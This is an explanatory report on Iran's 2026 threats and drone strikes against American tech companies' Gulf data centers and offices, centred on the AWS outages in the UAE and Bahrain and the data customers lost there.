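# Iran's targeting of American tech companies' infrastructure in the Gulf during the 2026 war

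## What were the 2026 war and the American data centers in its path?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran fired back at Israel and at the Arab states that host American forces. On 1 March Iranian drones damaged data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Over the following month Iran named Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir and other companies as targets alongside Amazon. In October and November, with the war still unsettled, Iran's top security official threatened the region's data centers again.

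### The war, February to December 2026

The 2026 war was Iran's second in under nine months. Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined that campaign in its last days. Nuclear talks resumed afterwards but failed when Tehran would not give up all uranium enrichment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026). The opening strikes of 28 February killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and on 8 March a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him.

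Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at American bases in Bahrain, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE. It also hit civilian infrastructure in the Gulf states, including airports, oil facilities and American data centers. Iran fired on tankers and freighters too, nearly closing the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil.

A two-week ceasefire took hold on 8 April (still 7 April in Washington), and the two sides later extended it indefinitely. Talks in Islamabad failed on 11 April, and President Trump announced a naval blockade the next day. Intermittent exchanges of fire continued, including Iranian attacks on American military targets in Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan on 11 June, as Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records.

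Three days after those attacks, Pakistan announced a deal. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on 17 June, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), or on 18 June, according to Xinhua. It formalized the ceasefire, lifted the blockade, reopened the strait and gave negotiators 60 days to reach a permanent settlement. In Al-Monitor's *Explainer-Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), analysts told Reuters that the wording was vague on key points. The memorandum also left Iran's nuclear program for later.

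The ceasefire broke down over the Strait of Hormuz. The United States blamed Iran for a drone attack on a merchant ship on 25 June and bombed Iran the next day. On 28 June the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the branch of Iran's armed forces that runs its missiles and drones, fired at American facilities in Kuwait and Bahrain. A larger round of fighting began in the second week of July. US Central Command reported hitting 90 targets in one night, and Trump declared the ceasefire "over". *Iran will halt attacks as long as US maintains pause* (Hafezi and Satter, 2026) reported that the Pentagon abruptly suspended its air strikes late on 24 July, after they had intensified over 13 nights. It also cited an Iranian official who said Iran would hold its fire for as long as the pause lasted.

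It lasted about five weeks. On 30 August, after the 60 days had run out, American forces struck what they called minelayers near the strait, and Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Jordan. By early September, a blockade was again cutting off Iran's oil exports.

Later that month, around the UN General Assembly, Iranian and American negotiators explored a deal in stages, starting with ending the blockade and reopening Hormuz. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first, according to Reuters reporting in MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026). Iran's proposal for a quick agreement similar to the June memorandum failed, but the two sides kept exchanging messages through mediators.

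In November, the United States prepared a task force against weapons and sanctioned goods crossing Iran's borders and the Caspian Sea while Qatar continued to mediate talks, Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Breakthrough ahead?*. In early December, the talks were stalled and the blockade was in force. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) counted six tanker incidents in the region between 4 and 6 December, five of them classed as attacks. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was no trust but that "the path of diplomacy is not closed".

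### When the large-scale fighting stopped

Accounts of the summer seem to contradict one another, mostly because they count from different events. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026), says the memorandum collapsed "days after" the signing, which fits the exchange of 26 to 28 June. Reuters puts the collapse in July, when Trump declared the ceasefire dead and an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Iran had stopped meeting its obligations. Al Jazeera says active hostilities largely ended with the memorandum, and the Council on Foreign Relations credits the April ceasefire and the memorandum together with halting large-scale fighting.

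These can nearly all be true, since an agreement can collapse without a return to full-scale war. The best single date for the end of large-scale fighting is 8 April. The memorandum came ten weeks later and put in writing a truce that was already in effect but holding poorly.

The full-scale war lasted just under six weeks, with a serious but smaller American campaign in July and lesser exchanges before and since. The July bombing ran for almost two weeks, hit bridges and other infrastructure, and drew Iranian strikes on neighboring countries. But the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Airstrikes have paused and talks are pressing forward* (2026), wrote at the time of efforts "to avert a return to all-out war" and noted that Israel had stayed out. By early December the fighting had still not returned to its early intensity.

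The distinction matters for the data centers because the October threat applied only if intense fighting resumed. The autumn strikes and counterstrikes had evidently not met that condition.

### Who speaks for Iran

Threats against American companies came from several Iranian bodies and media outlets, and they do not carry equal weight. Under Iran's constitution the Supreme Leader commands the armed forces and has the last word on war. Below the Leader, the voices that matter here are these:

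- **The IRGC** answers to the Supreme Leader and is separate from the regular army. Its formal statements, which it issues through its own outlet, Sepah News, are the nearest thing to a declaration by the people who would do the firing.
- **Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters** directs operations across both the IRGC and the regular army. Xinhua calls it Iran's main military command, and it was this headquarters that announced the full closure of Hormuz on 11 June. (An IRGC construction conglomerate has almost the same name.)
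- **The Supreme National Security Council** brings together political and military leaders under the president, and its decisions need the Supreme Leader's approval. Its secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, is a former IRGC commander-in-chief, as Press TV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026) introduces him. Rezaei speaks with great authority about policy, but an interview with the secretary is neither a council decision nor a military order.
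- **Tasnim and Fars** are semi-official news agencies linked to the IRGC. They often carry its thinking, and sometimes its statements, but an article in either is not by itself an official position.

The state also has its own media, chiefly the news agency IRNA and the English-language broadcaster Press TV. They relay statements from officials of every kind, so the significance of a report depends on which official it quotes.

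Tasnim published the first of the two main target lists, on 11 March, but the IRGC itself issued the second, on 31 March, so only the second was a formal threat by an armed force.

Even formal Iranian statements may conflict with one another. Michael Singh, a former White House Middle East official now at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, told the Associated Press in July that Iran's leadership was fractured, with factions competing for control. Official statements may also be false. Early in the war, the IRGC said it had struck the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with four missiles, which an American official denied. An IRGC statement that it has hit a data center is good evidence of what the IRGC wants people to believe it attacked, but the hit itself needs confirmation from the company, the host government or independent evidence such as satellite images.

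### Data centers, cloud regions and availability zones

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers, along with the power supply, cooling and fiber-optic links they need. The industry measures a data center's size in megawatts of electrical power, because power limits how many servers it can run. Cloud companies rent out those servers over the internet. A bank in Dubai, for example, can keep its accounts and run its phone app on Amazon's servers.

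AWS sells this capacity by cloud region, a group of data centers in one area that customers buy as a single location. Each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with power and networks separate from those of the other zones. AWS places a region's zones kilometers apart but keeps them within about 100 kilometers of one another so that copies of the same data can stay synchronized with very little delay.

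Customers who spread their work across several zones keep running if one zone burns or loses power. This works well against fires, floods and power cuts, which rarely strike two sites on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit two. The remaining protection is then to run from another region, which costs more, takes preparation and may not be open to banks and public bodies whose regulators want data kept inside the country.

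AI campuses are a newer kind of site, filled with specialized chips for training and running AI models. Developers measure the planned power capacity of the largest campuses in gigawatts. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### What American companies had in the Gulf before the war

American cloud companies were well established in the Gulf by February 2026. Their own announcements give this picture of the main sites, with the year each region opened where one is shown:

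| Company | Working cloud regions | Announced or under construction |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Bahrain (2019), UAE (2022) | Saudi Arabia, due in 2026, with a planned $5.3 billion |
| Microsoft | Two in the UAE (2019), Qatar (2022) | Saudi Arabia, due in 2026; 200 megawatts more in the UAE |
| Google | Qatar and Saudi Arabia (both 2023) | An AI hub in Saudi Arabia with the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund |
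| Oracle | Two in the UAE, two in Saudi Arabia | A share in running Stargate UAE |
| OpenAI | None | Stargate UAE: 1 gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |

The middle column shows what people and businesses in the region depended on every day. Damage to any of it could stop payments or take a government website offline within minutes.

Stargate UAE was the most prominent of the building projects. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Emirati AI company G42 announced it in May 2025 as the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 was to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. When the war began, it was mainly a construction site, so a strike would have cost money, delayed construction and frightened investors, but few customers would have lost service.

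Offices made up the rest of the American presence. IBM, Nvidia and Palantir operated in the Gulf mainly through staff, sales and products running in other people's buildings. The big cloud companies also had offices, many of them in Dubai. Saudi Arabia had added to the number of offices by reserving most government contracts, from 2024, for foreign companies with a regional headquarters in the kingdom. Destroying an office could kill employees but would barely affect the cloud, so Iranian lists that include both offices and data centers cover two different kinds of target.

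A data center project with an American name may be owned by a local company. Microsoft's extra 200 megawatts, for example, were to come through Khazna, a data center company in the Emirati group G42. An attack on "American" infrastructure in the UAE may therefore destroy Emirati property in a country that did not start the war.

Spending is harder to measure than capacity in megawatts, because companies announce plans that span many years and count different things in them. Microsoft put its UAE spending from 2023 to the end of 2029 at $15.2 billion, and it had spent a little under half of that by the end of 2025. Amazon spoke of spending $5 billion in the UAE through 2036. Together with Amazon's Saudi plan, these figures total about $25 billion.

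*Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV, gives a figure about eighty times the sum of those three plans. Including Stargate UAE does not close the gap. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a common industry estimate in 2025, the entire 5-gigawatt campus would cost around $250 billion, and most of it did not yet exist. The $2 trillion figure is best read as an Iranian claim about how much America stands to lose.

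Washington had encouraged the construction of data centers in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), a critique of American policy, argues that the US government made hosting and investing in such sites a "loyalty test" for its Gulf partners and then put them to military use as well. Military use of a particular data center would bear directly on whether Iran could lawfully attack it.

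## Which companies and sites did Iran name as targets?

Iran's spring threats against American technology companies came from a news agency, the IRGC and the spokesman of the joint military headquarters. The table also includes a threat against banks, the only formal military threat on the day the first technology list appeared.

| Date | Issuer | Channel | What the threat covered | When Iran would attack |
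|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters | State media | Banks and economic centers | No date |
| 11 March | Tasnim | Telegram and X | 29 sites of seven technology companies | No date |
| 31 March | IRGC | Sepah News and Telegram | 18 companies, without specific sites | From 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April, after any assassination in Iran |
| 3 April | Khatam al-Anbiya's spokesman | Video | Energy and communications sites, with images of Stargate UAE | If the United States attacked Iran's power infrastructure |

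### The 11 March list

Overnight into 11 March, an attack hit a building in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, a large public bank with historical ties to the military. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, the spokesman for the Khatam al-Anbiya headquarters, said the attack was forcing Iran to target "economic centres and banks" linked to the United States and Israel, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. The headquarters told people across the region to stay a kilometer away from banks. It did not name any technology company.

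Those names came from Tasnim, which listed sites belonging to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir in a separate post the same day. It wrote that Iran's range of potential targets was growing as the conflict turned into "infrastructure warfare". Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets* (2026) pointed out that Tasnim cited no source for this. Readers therefore could not tell whether the list came from the armed forces or from Tasnim's own staff.

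The clearest count is in *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It lists six sites for IBM, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, for a total of 29.

CSIS places the sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE but does not say how many were in each country. The Israeli sites included offices in Tel Aviv, Haifa, Herzliya and Beersheba, according to Calcalist's *Iran targets American tech centers in Israel*. Calcalist also reports that a missile had already struck Microsoft's Beersheba offices during the June 2025 war. CSIS does not list Saudi Arabia, although Google and Oracle both had working cloud regions there.

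The 29 sites probably included more offices than data centers, though CSIS calls them all "facilities" and does not separate the two. IBM, Nvidia and Palantir account for 12 of the 29, and these companies operated in the Gulf mainly through staff and sales. In *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, Desmarais (2026) gives Palantir's main offices in Tel Aviv, offices of Amazon and Microsoft, and an Nvidia engineering center as Israeli examples. Desmarais also identifies two data centers on the list, the Amazon sites in the UAE that Iran had already hit on 1 March.

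Tasnim gave a short reason for listing each site. Desmarais found that most were listed for developing AI or coordinating cloud services. Tasnim accused four offices of Google, IBM and Oracle of providing infrastructure to "military entities".

### Why reports of the first list disagree

Some reports round the 29 sites up to "about 30". Amazon was on the list, though some reports omit it. CSIS, Calcalist, Oman Observer and Desmarais all include it, and Desmarais's article reproduces screenshots of Tasnim's post. Al Jazeera named six companies and left Amazon out, for reasons that are unclear, and other outlets copied its account. Gizmodo's *Iran Includes American Tech Giants on List of New Targets* repeats the six names. MediaPost's *Iran Names Amazon, Google, Microsoft 'Legitimate Targets'* (2026) has Amazon in its headline but lists Al Jazeera's six companies in the text.

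The phrase "the enemy's technological infrastructure" comes from Tasnim's caption. According to The Jerusalem Post, CBS News translated the full caption as "The enemy's technological infrastructure: Iran's new targets in the region". Martin's *Iran Threatens American Tech Companies in US-Israel War* quotes a version that has "new goals" instead of "new targets". The Persian word *hadaf* can mean either, but "targets" makes more sense in a caption above a list of buildings.

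Fars had used similar language before Tasnim, writing on Telegram earlier in March of a blow to "the enemy's technological and information infrastructure", according to TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate*. Fars claimed strikes on both Amazon and Microsoft but did not explain where or how Iran had hit Microsoft.

More importantly, Oman Observer translated Tasnim as writing that Iran's "potential targets" were expanding, while Martin's translation has "legitimate targets". "Legitimate" implies a legal right to attack, whereas "potential" makes the line a forecast. Many headlines used "legitimate", which made the post sound more like an official ruling than the other translation supports.

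Several accounts also credited the list to the wrong body. MediaPost attributed it to the IRGC and to Iran's government. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, treated it as a list of targets that the IRGC had defined. The mistake is understandable because Tasnim is linked to the IRGC, but no armed force had publicly claimed the list as its own.

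### The 31 March list

The IRGC issued its own threat on 31 March. Some outlets identified it only as a Telegram post, which left some doubt about who wrote it. The Free Press Journal and Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026) both traced it to Sepah News, so it counts as a formal statement. Quartz reported that Tasnim also carried the threat, but this time Tasnim was relaying the IRGC's words.

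The IRGC named 18 companies. Six were already on Tasnim's list: Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The other 12 were new: Apple, Boeing, Cisco, Dell, G42, General Electric, HP, Intel, JPMorgan Chase, Meta, Spire Solutions and Tesla. The full list appears in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026), and GDN Online gives the same 18.

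G42 and Spire Solutions, a cybersecurity provider in Dubai, are the two Emirati companies among the 18. Capacity overlooked Spire when it described G42 as apparently the only non-US company on the list. The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) contains the same error.

Amazon, the only company whose data centers Iran had certainly damaged, was not among the 18. The Next Web included it anyway, listing 19 names under a headline that gave the number as 18. *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026), an Anadolu report in The Express Tribune, also counted AWS among the companies on the list. The IRGC gave no reason for leaving Amazon out, and the omission does not show that Iran had stopped targeting the company. The same Anadolu report noted that on 1 April the Financial Times reported another strike that had damaged Amazon's operations in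 Bahrain.

The IRGC accused American technology and AI companies of helping to design and track assassinations in Iran. It said the companies should expect "the destruction of their relevant units in exchange for every assassination in Iran" (GDN Online's translation) from 8 pm Tehran time (16:30 GMT) on 1 April. The threat was that any assassination after that time would set off an attack, though many reports called the time a deadline.

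Translations differ on what the IRGC threatened to destroy for each assassination. Quartz quotes it as promising that "an American company will be destroyed". The Next Web translates the target as "one facility or unit" belonging to the companies, and bne IntelliNews and GDN Online use similar wording. The threat against a single facility is better supported and more plausible, since Iran could hardly destroy a company like Apple by bombing its premises in the Gulf.

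The IRGC told employees of the 18 companies to leave their workplaces immediately. It also urged everyone living within a kilometer of the companies' premises "across all countries in the region" to move to safety, according to LatestLY.

This was a threat of physical attack, since a cyberattack would not require clearing the streets for a kilometer around an office. TechCentral.ie's *Iran threatens cyberattacks on 18 American tech giants* (2026) misreported it as a cyber threat. It also described the earlier attacks on Amazon's data centers as cyberattacks, although Amazon had said drones hit them. The Next Web suggested that Iran might begin with cyberattacks, but that was its own forecast.

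### From a news agency's list to a military threat

Unlike the threat Tasnim published on 11 March, the one on 31 March was an official IRGC statement and included a start time and a condition. Tom's Hardware called it a marked escalation in rhetoric, which seems right. But it was less specific about locations. Tasnim had identified particular sites in four countries, while the IRGC named companies without specifying which of their premises in the region were in danger.

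The IRGC did not formally adopt Tasnim's 29 sites. Its own statement left out Amazon, which had five sites on Tasnim's list, and did not identify individual facilities. The two lists share six companies and a similar view of American technology, but calling the 29 sites "the IRGC's target list" combines two documents. Capacity cautioned that nobody had independently verified that a formal military targeting list existed, and that caution applies to both lists. Public threats show what Iran wanted companies to fear, but its real plans may have been different.

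The 12 additions also took the list well beyond cloud computing. Cisco, Dell, HP and Intel make equipment and chips, Boeing and General Electric supply the American military, and JPMorgan Chase is a bank. The Next Web found Tesla hard to explain on military grounds. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told Anadolu that Iran named such a wide range of companies to raise the cost of the whole economic relationship between the United States and the Gulf. That motive would explain the choice of Tesla and JPMorgan better than the IRGC's accusation about assassinations does.

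### The Stargate UAE video, 3 April

OpenAI was on neither list, but four of its partners in Stargate UAE (Cisco, G42, Nvidia and Oracle) were among the 18 companies. On 3 April, Zolfaghari released a video that pointed to the project itself.

In the video, Zolfaghari said that if the United States attacked Iran's power facilities, Iran would respond with "complete and utter annihilation". TechSpot reported that the threat covered power plants, energy infrastructure, and information and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. The video then zoomed in on a satellite view of a seemingly empty spot near Abu Dhabi, with a caption saying that nothing stayed hidden from Iran "though hidden by Google". This was followed by a night-vision image of the Stargate site. The video also showed a photograph of several chief executives, including Sam Altman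 of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

The IRGC's threat, as TechSpot reports it, was worded to cover whole classes of facilities, but the images clearly singled out Stargate. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) slightly overstated this in reporting that the IRGC had threatened to annihilate the campus and had singled it out by name for the first time. DataCenterNews considered the threat the first time the IRGC had identified a specific facility instead of listing companies in general terms. It also quoted Zolfaghari as saying Iran would treat "all ICT companies in the region" as legitimate targets, which would reach far beyond the 18 companies.

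The technology press generally called Zolfaghari an IRGC spokesman. Zolfaghari holds an IRGC rank but spoke for Khatam al-Anbiya, the joint command headquarters, when threatening banks on 11 March. The April video probably came from the headquarters too, and if so, it carried the joint command's authority.

The evidence for this threat is good, because the video was public and several outlets described the same scenes. Iran made the threat conditional on American attacks on its power supply, which Washington was threatening at the time, whereas the 31 March threat depended on assassinations. The April ceasefire came five days after this threat. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued on 9 April that the target sets remained active despite the truce, and that the threat was more than rhetoric because Iran had already struck commercial data centers. In November, Rezaei threatened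 AI facilities under construction in the region, as i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026) reported.

### How the companies replied

The companies said little in public. Desmarais asked all seven on Tasnim's list for comment, and none replied immediately. According to Phillips, in *Iran Says It Will Attack US Tech Companies in Middle East*, AWS said on 24 March that it was working with authorities, putting staff safety first and helping customers move to other regions. That statement was about an outage in Bahrain, not about being named as a target.

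Intel was the first of the 18 companies to respond to the IRGC's threat, according to The Free Press Journal's *Intel Responds To Iran Threat To US Tech Firms* (2026). Intel told CNBC that its team's safety was its "number one priority" and that it was taking steps to protect workers and facilities. TechCentral.ie reported that Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase declined to comment.

Some companies began taking precautions well before either list appeared. Calcalist reported that, at the start of the war, American officials warned the managers of companies that Tasnim later listed that Iran might attack their Israeli offices. Microsoft and Google then advised employees in Israel to work remotely, even as the country's civil defense authority was allowing more people back into offices.

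## What happened to Amazon's data centers on 1 March?

Drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS confirmed all three strikes on its public status page. The UAE region lost two of its three availability zones, and the Bahrain region lost one. AWS at first expected repairs to take hours, but in September it told customers that it could not restore data they had kept only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to be hit.

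### From "objects" to drone strikes

The best record of the attack is AWS's log of customer updates. In the first entry, at 4:51 pm UAE time on Sunday 1 March, AWS reported only unspecified "issues", which it soon attributed to "a localized power issue". Almost five hours later, it said the cause was unidentified "objects" that had struck a data center, "creating sparks and fire".

When a reporter asked, Amazon pointed to its status page and did not confirm an Iranian attack, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Early on 3 March, about 36 hours after the first strike, AWS first said that drones had hit its buildings, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. AWS wrote that two facilities in the UAE "were directly struck" and that a drone strike "in close proximity" had damaged one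 in Bahrain. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) called this a significant departure from earlier references to objects.

AWS's vague wording may have been honest at first, since firefighters had control of the building and the company may not have known whether a drone, a missile or wreckage from an interception had hit it. That explanation is less plausible for the hours that followed, especially after two more zones failed the next morning. The 3 March update still did not name Iran and referred only to "the ongoing conflict in the Middle East". But Iran was attacking both countries at the time and later claimed responsibility, so there is little doubt that it launched the drones.

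| Time in the UAE | Event, according to AWS |
|---|---|
| 1 March, about 4:30 pm | Objects strike a data center in the first UAE zone |
| 1 March, 4:51 pm | AWS starts investigating |
| 1 March, 9:41 pm | AWS mentions "objects", sparks and fire |
| 2 March, 9:56 am | AWS starts investigating a failure in one Bahrain zone |
| 2 March, 9:59 am | AWS starts investigating further failures in the UAE |
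| 2 March, 10:46 am | AWS confirms that a second UAE zone has a power problem |
| 3 March, 4:19 am | AWS attributes the damage in both countries to drone strikes |

The time of the first strike is approximate. Elsewhere in the log, AWS says the first zone lost power at about 4 pm, half an hour before the reported time of impact.

Many reports date all three strikes to 1 March, but the second and third failures came on the morning of 2 March in the Gulf, when it was still the evening of 1 March in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. AWS recorded when it noticed each failure, not when each drone hit, so the second and third strikes may have come somewhat earlier than the times in the table.

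### How the damage became an outage

AWS gave the fullest account of the first site. The impact started a fire, and the fire department shut off the main power while it put the fire out. It also shut off the generators that normally keep a data center running through a power cut, so the servers went down. AWS then had to wait for official permission to turn the power back on.

Across the three sites, AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from "fire suppression activities". That phrase could refer to automatic systems inside the buildings, as some outlets assumed, or equally to firefighters' hoses. AWS had to repair the buildings, the cooling and the electrical systems, and make sure that its staff could work there safely. It also planned to check the stored data carefully before bringing the two UAE zones back online.

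In Bahrain, a drone damaged the site without hitting it directly, and one zone lost power. AWS did not say which equipment had failed.

AWS said that drones had struck two facilities in the UAE. A zone can contain several facilities, and according to Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, Amazon generally sets up its services so that if one data center is lost, others in the same zone take over. Losing several at once, he said, could leave too little capacity (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). In the UAE, a hit on one facility per zone apparently crippled both zones. Amazon does not usually disclose how many data centers it has, so it is unclear whether these zones had few other facilities to fall back on or depended heavily on the damaged ones.

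### Why losing a second zone was so much worse

AWS designed S3, the file storage service behind many websites and apps, to survive the complete loss of one zone. AWS reported that the service "continued to operate normally" after the first zone failed. When the second zone failed, customers had trouble saving and retrieving files.

One reason is how cloud services protect data. Suppose a database keeps a copy of each record in three zones and accepts a change only when two copies agree. If one zone goes down, the database can still compare the other two copies and keep working. If a second zone goes down, it has nothing to check the last copy against, so it must refuse changes or risk storing errors. Many cloud databases work roughly like this.

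Capacity is another reason. If three zones share the work equally, and each can handle 50% more than its usual load, any two can do all the work, but one alone can do only half. After the first zone failed in the UAE region, AWS warned that new virtual computers might take longer to start because demand had shifted to the remaining zones. After the second failed, customers could not start new ones anywhere in the region, though AWS expected those already running in the third zone to keep working.

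The zones also share some of the systems that customers use to control their services, so even the first failure caused problems outside the damaged zone. AWS wrote that customers who ran their applications across several zones were "not impacted", but others had trouble reassigning network addresses, a step in moving traffic from a failed server to a working one. AWS confirmed that it had fixed this at about 6 am on 2 March, four hours before it noticed the second failure. That failure disrupted the console, the web page where customers manage their services.

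The table gives the state of the main services in the UAE on 3 March, when AWS stopped posting regular public updates.

| Service | What it does | State on 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| EC2 | Rents out virtual computers | AWS was limiting how many new ones customers could start |
| S3 | Stores files | New files worked; many older ones were still out of reach |
| DynamoDB | Runs fast databases for apps | Error rates still high |
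| Lambda | Runs customers' code on demand | Impaired until S3 and DynamoDB recovered |
| RDS | Runs conventional databases | Impaired until S3 and DynamoDB recovered |

S3 recovered unevenly. AWS could change its software to store new files on working equipment, but many older files were on machines in the damaged buildings, and a software update could not restore access to them.

Amazon confirmed that the strikes had disrupted about 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones* lists 25 services as interrupted and 34 others as affected. AWS's list of affected services in the UAE later grew to more than 130.

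### Who lost service

The outage quickly affected people who did not use Amazon directly. The large banks Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruptions. So did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and the data company Snowflake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reports that government entities also relied on the impaired services.

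The AWS failure also disrupted Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis that run on AWS and other clouds. Snowflake's own customers lost access, so a business could lose an important system even if it had no contract with Amazon. According to Snowflake's *AWS* incident notice, customers might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage their data.

Few people outside the Gulf would have noticed the disruption, though it was a serious problem for a bank in Abu Dhabi. Chan described it as "localized and limited", in contrast with earlier AWS software failures that had interrupted services around the world. AWS runs its regions largely separately, so a fire in the UAE does not stop a website hosted in Ireland.

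These reports give few details about how badly each company was affected. A bank that "reported disruptions" may have lost its phone app for an hour or for several days. The Record noted that Amazon did not say whether any of its employees had been hurt.

### What AWS told customers to do

On the afternoon of 1 March, AWS recommended that customers switch to the other UAE zones. Those who moved into the second zone would have lost service again the following morning.

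AWS soon began recommending that customers leave the region. Shortly after midnight it suggested that they consider other regions if they could. By the evening of 2 March it was telling them to carry out their disaster recovery plans and restore their backups elsewhere, "ideally in Europe". On 3 March it "strongly" recommended that anyone running systems in the Middle East move them out, and suggested the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific.

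Moving was easiest for customers who already had copies of their data abroad. The rest had to extract their data from a damaged region while thousands of others were presumably trying to do the same. AWS also told customers to consider any rules on where their data must stay.

### Recovery and lost data

AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time, from "multiple hours" on 1 March to "at least a day" on 2 March and "prolonged" by early 3 March. A month later, Kantrowitz (2026), in *Iran Strikes Leave Amazon Availability Zones “Hard Down” in Bahrain and Dubai*, reported that Amazon had described two zones as "hard down" in an internal message and advised employees to give both regions a lower priority. Kong, which makes software that manages connections between applications, declared an "indefinite outage" of its Middle East service on 2 April (Kong, *Major outage in Konnect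 Middle East region*, 2026). By then, further attacks had added to the damage.

On 30 April, AWS announced that repairs would take several months. It called the Bahrain region "unavailable" and said that the UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, although some systems there still worked. Customers still in the UAE region could move some of their systems, but MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* notice told users of its database service that there were no recovery options for data held only in Bahrain.

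AWS gave its final assessment on 15 September. In the UAE, it could not restore anything that customers had kept only in the first zone, which it labels mec1-az2. It was still trying to recover data from the other two zones and was replacing the damaged infrastructure. In Bahrain, the loss covered the entire region. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring what customers had not moved in time.

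Some customers permanently lost data, but probably a minority. AWS said that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or copies of data that had remained accessible. It did not say how many customers had lost data or how much.

The March strikes caused only part of this. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) links the losses in both countries to the attacks in early March. But Bahrain lost only one zone then, and AWS says most customers moved out before a second zone was disrupted in April, which made the region unavailable. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), AWS said the combined damage exceeded what its multi-zone services were designed to withstand.

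The UAE loss is easier to trace to 1 March because the zone whose data is gone was the first one hit. Later damage may also have contributed. Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* that Iran had hit the company's data centers in the two countries multiple times. AWS described the third UAE zone as working normally in March, but it was among the "affected" zones by September, and AWS did not explain why in its log.

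As of mid-November, AWS had posted no updates on either region since September. It had promised more news about the UAE "in the coming months" and about Bahrain in early 2027.

### What the damage cost

By 30 April, AWS had suspended "relevant billing operations" in both regions while it worked to restore them. It did not specify which charges this covered. Suspending bills does not necessarily cancel them, so the statement does not confirm that customers were exempt from charges for March.

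Amazon's overall results do not show how much the damage cost, but they give a sense of scale. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS grew 28% in the period that included the March strikes, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. In the second quarter, when both regions had problems throughout, AWS took in $42.2 billion, according to Haranas. A hypothetical cost of $500 million would have been a little over 1% of that quarter's revenue.

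Replacing the buildings would also cost a small part of the $220 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026. One new campus in Louisiana accounts for $6 billion of its announced projects. The loss could be much worse for customers, because a small company that kept its only records in Bahrain may not have been able to replace them.

### Was this the first attack of its kind?

The Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a "hyperscale" cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware. Hyperscale providers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run cloud services on an enormous scale. The Stack wrote more cautiously that this "appears to be" the first physical attack on such a company's data center.

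With those qualifications, the claim is probably right. The missile that hit Microsoft's offices in Beersheba in June 2025 does not contradict it, because the offices were not a data center. A Russian missile had already hit a Ukrainian government data center early in the 2022 invasion. The March 2026 attack was new because it hit a major commercial cloud that thousands of unrelated customers shared.

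### Did Iran aim at Amazon?

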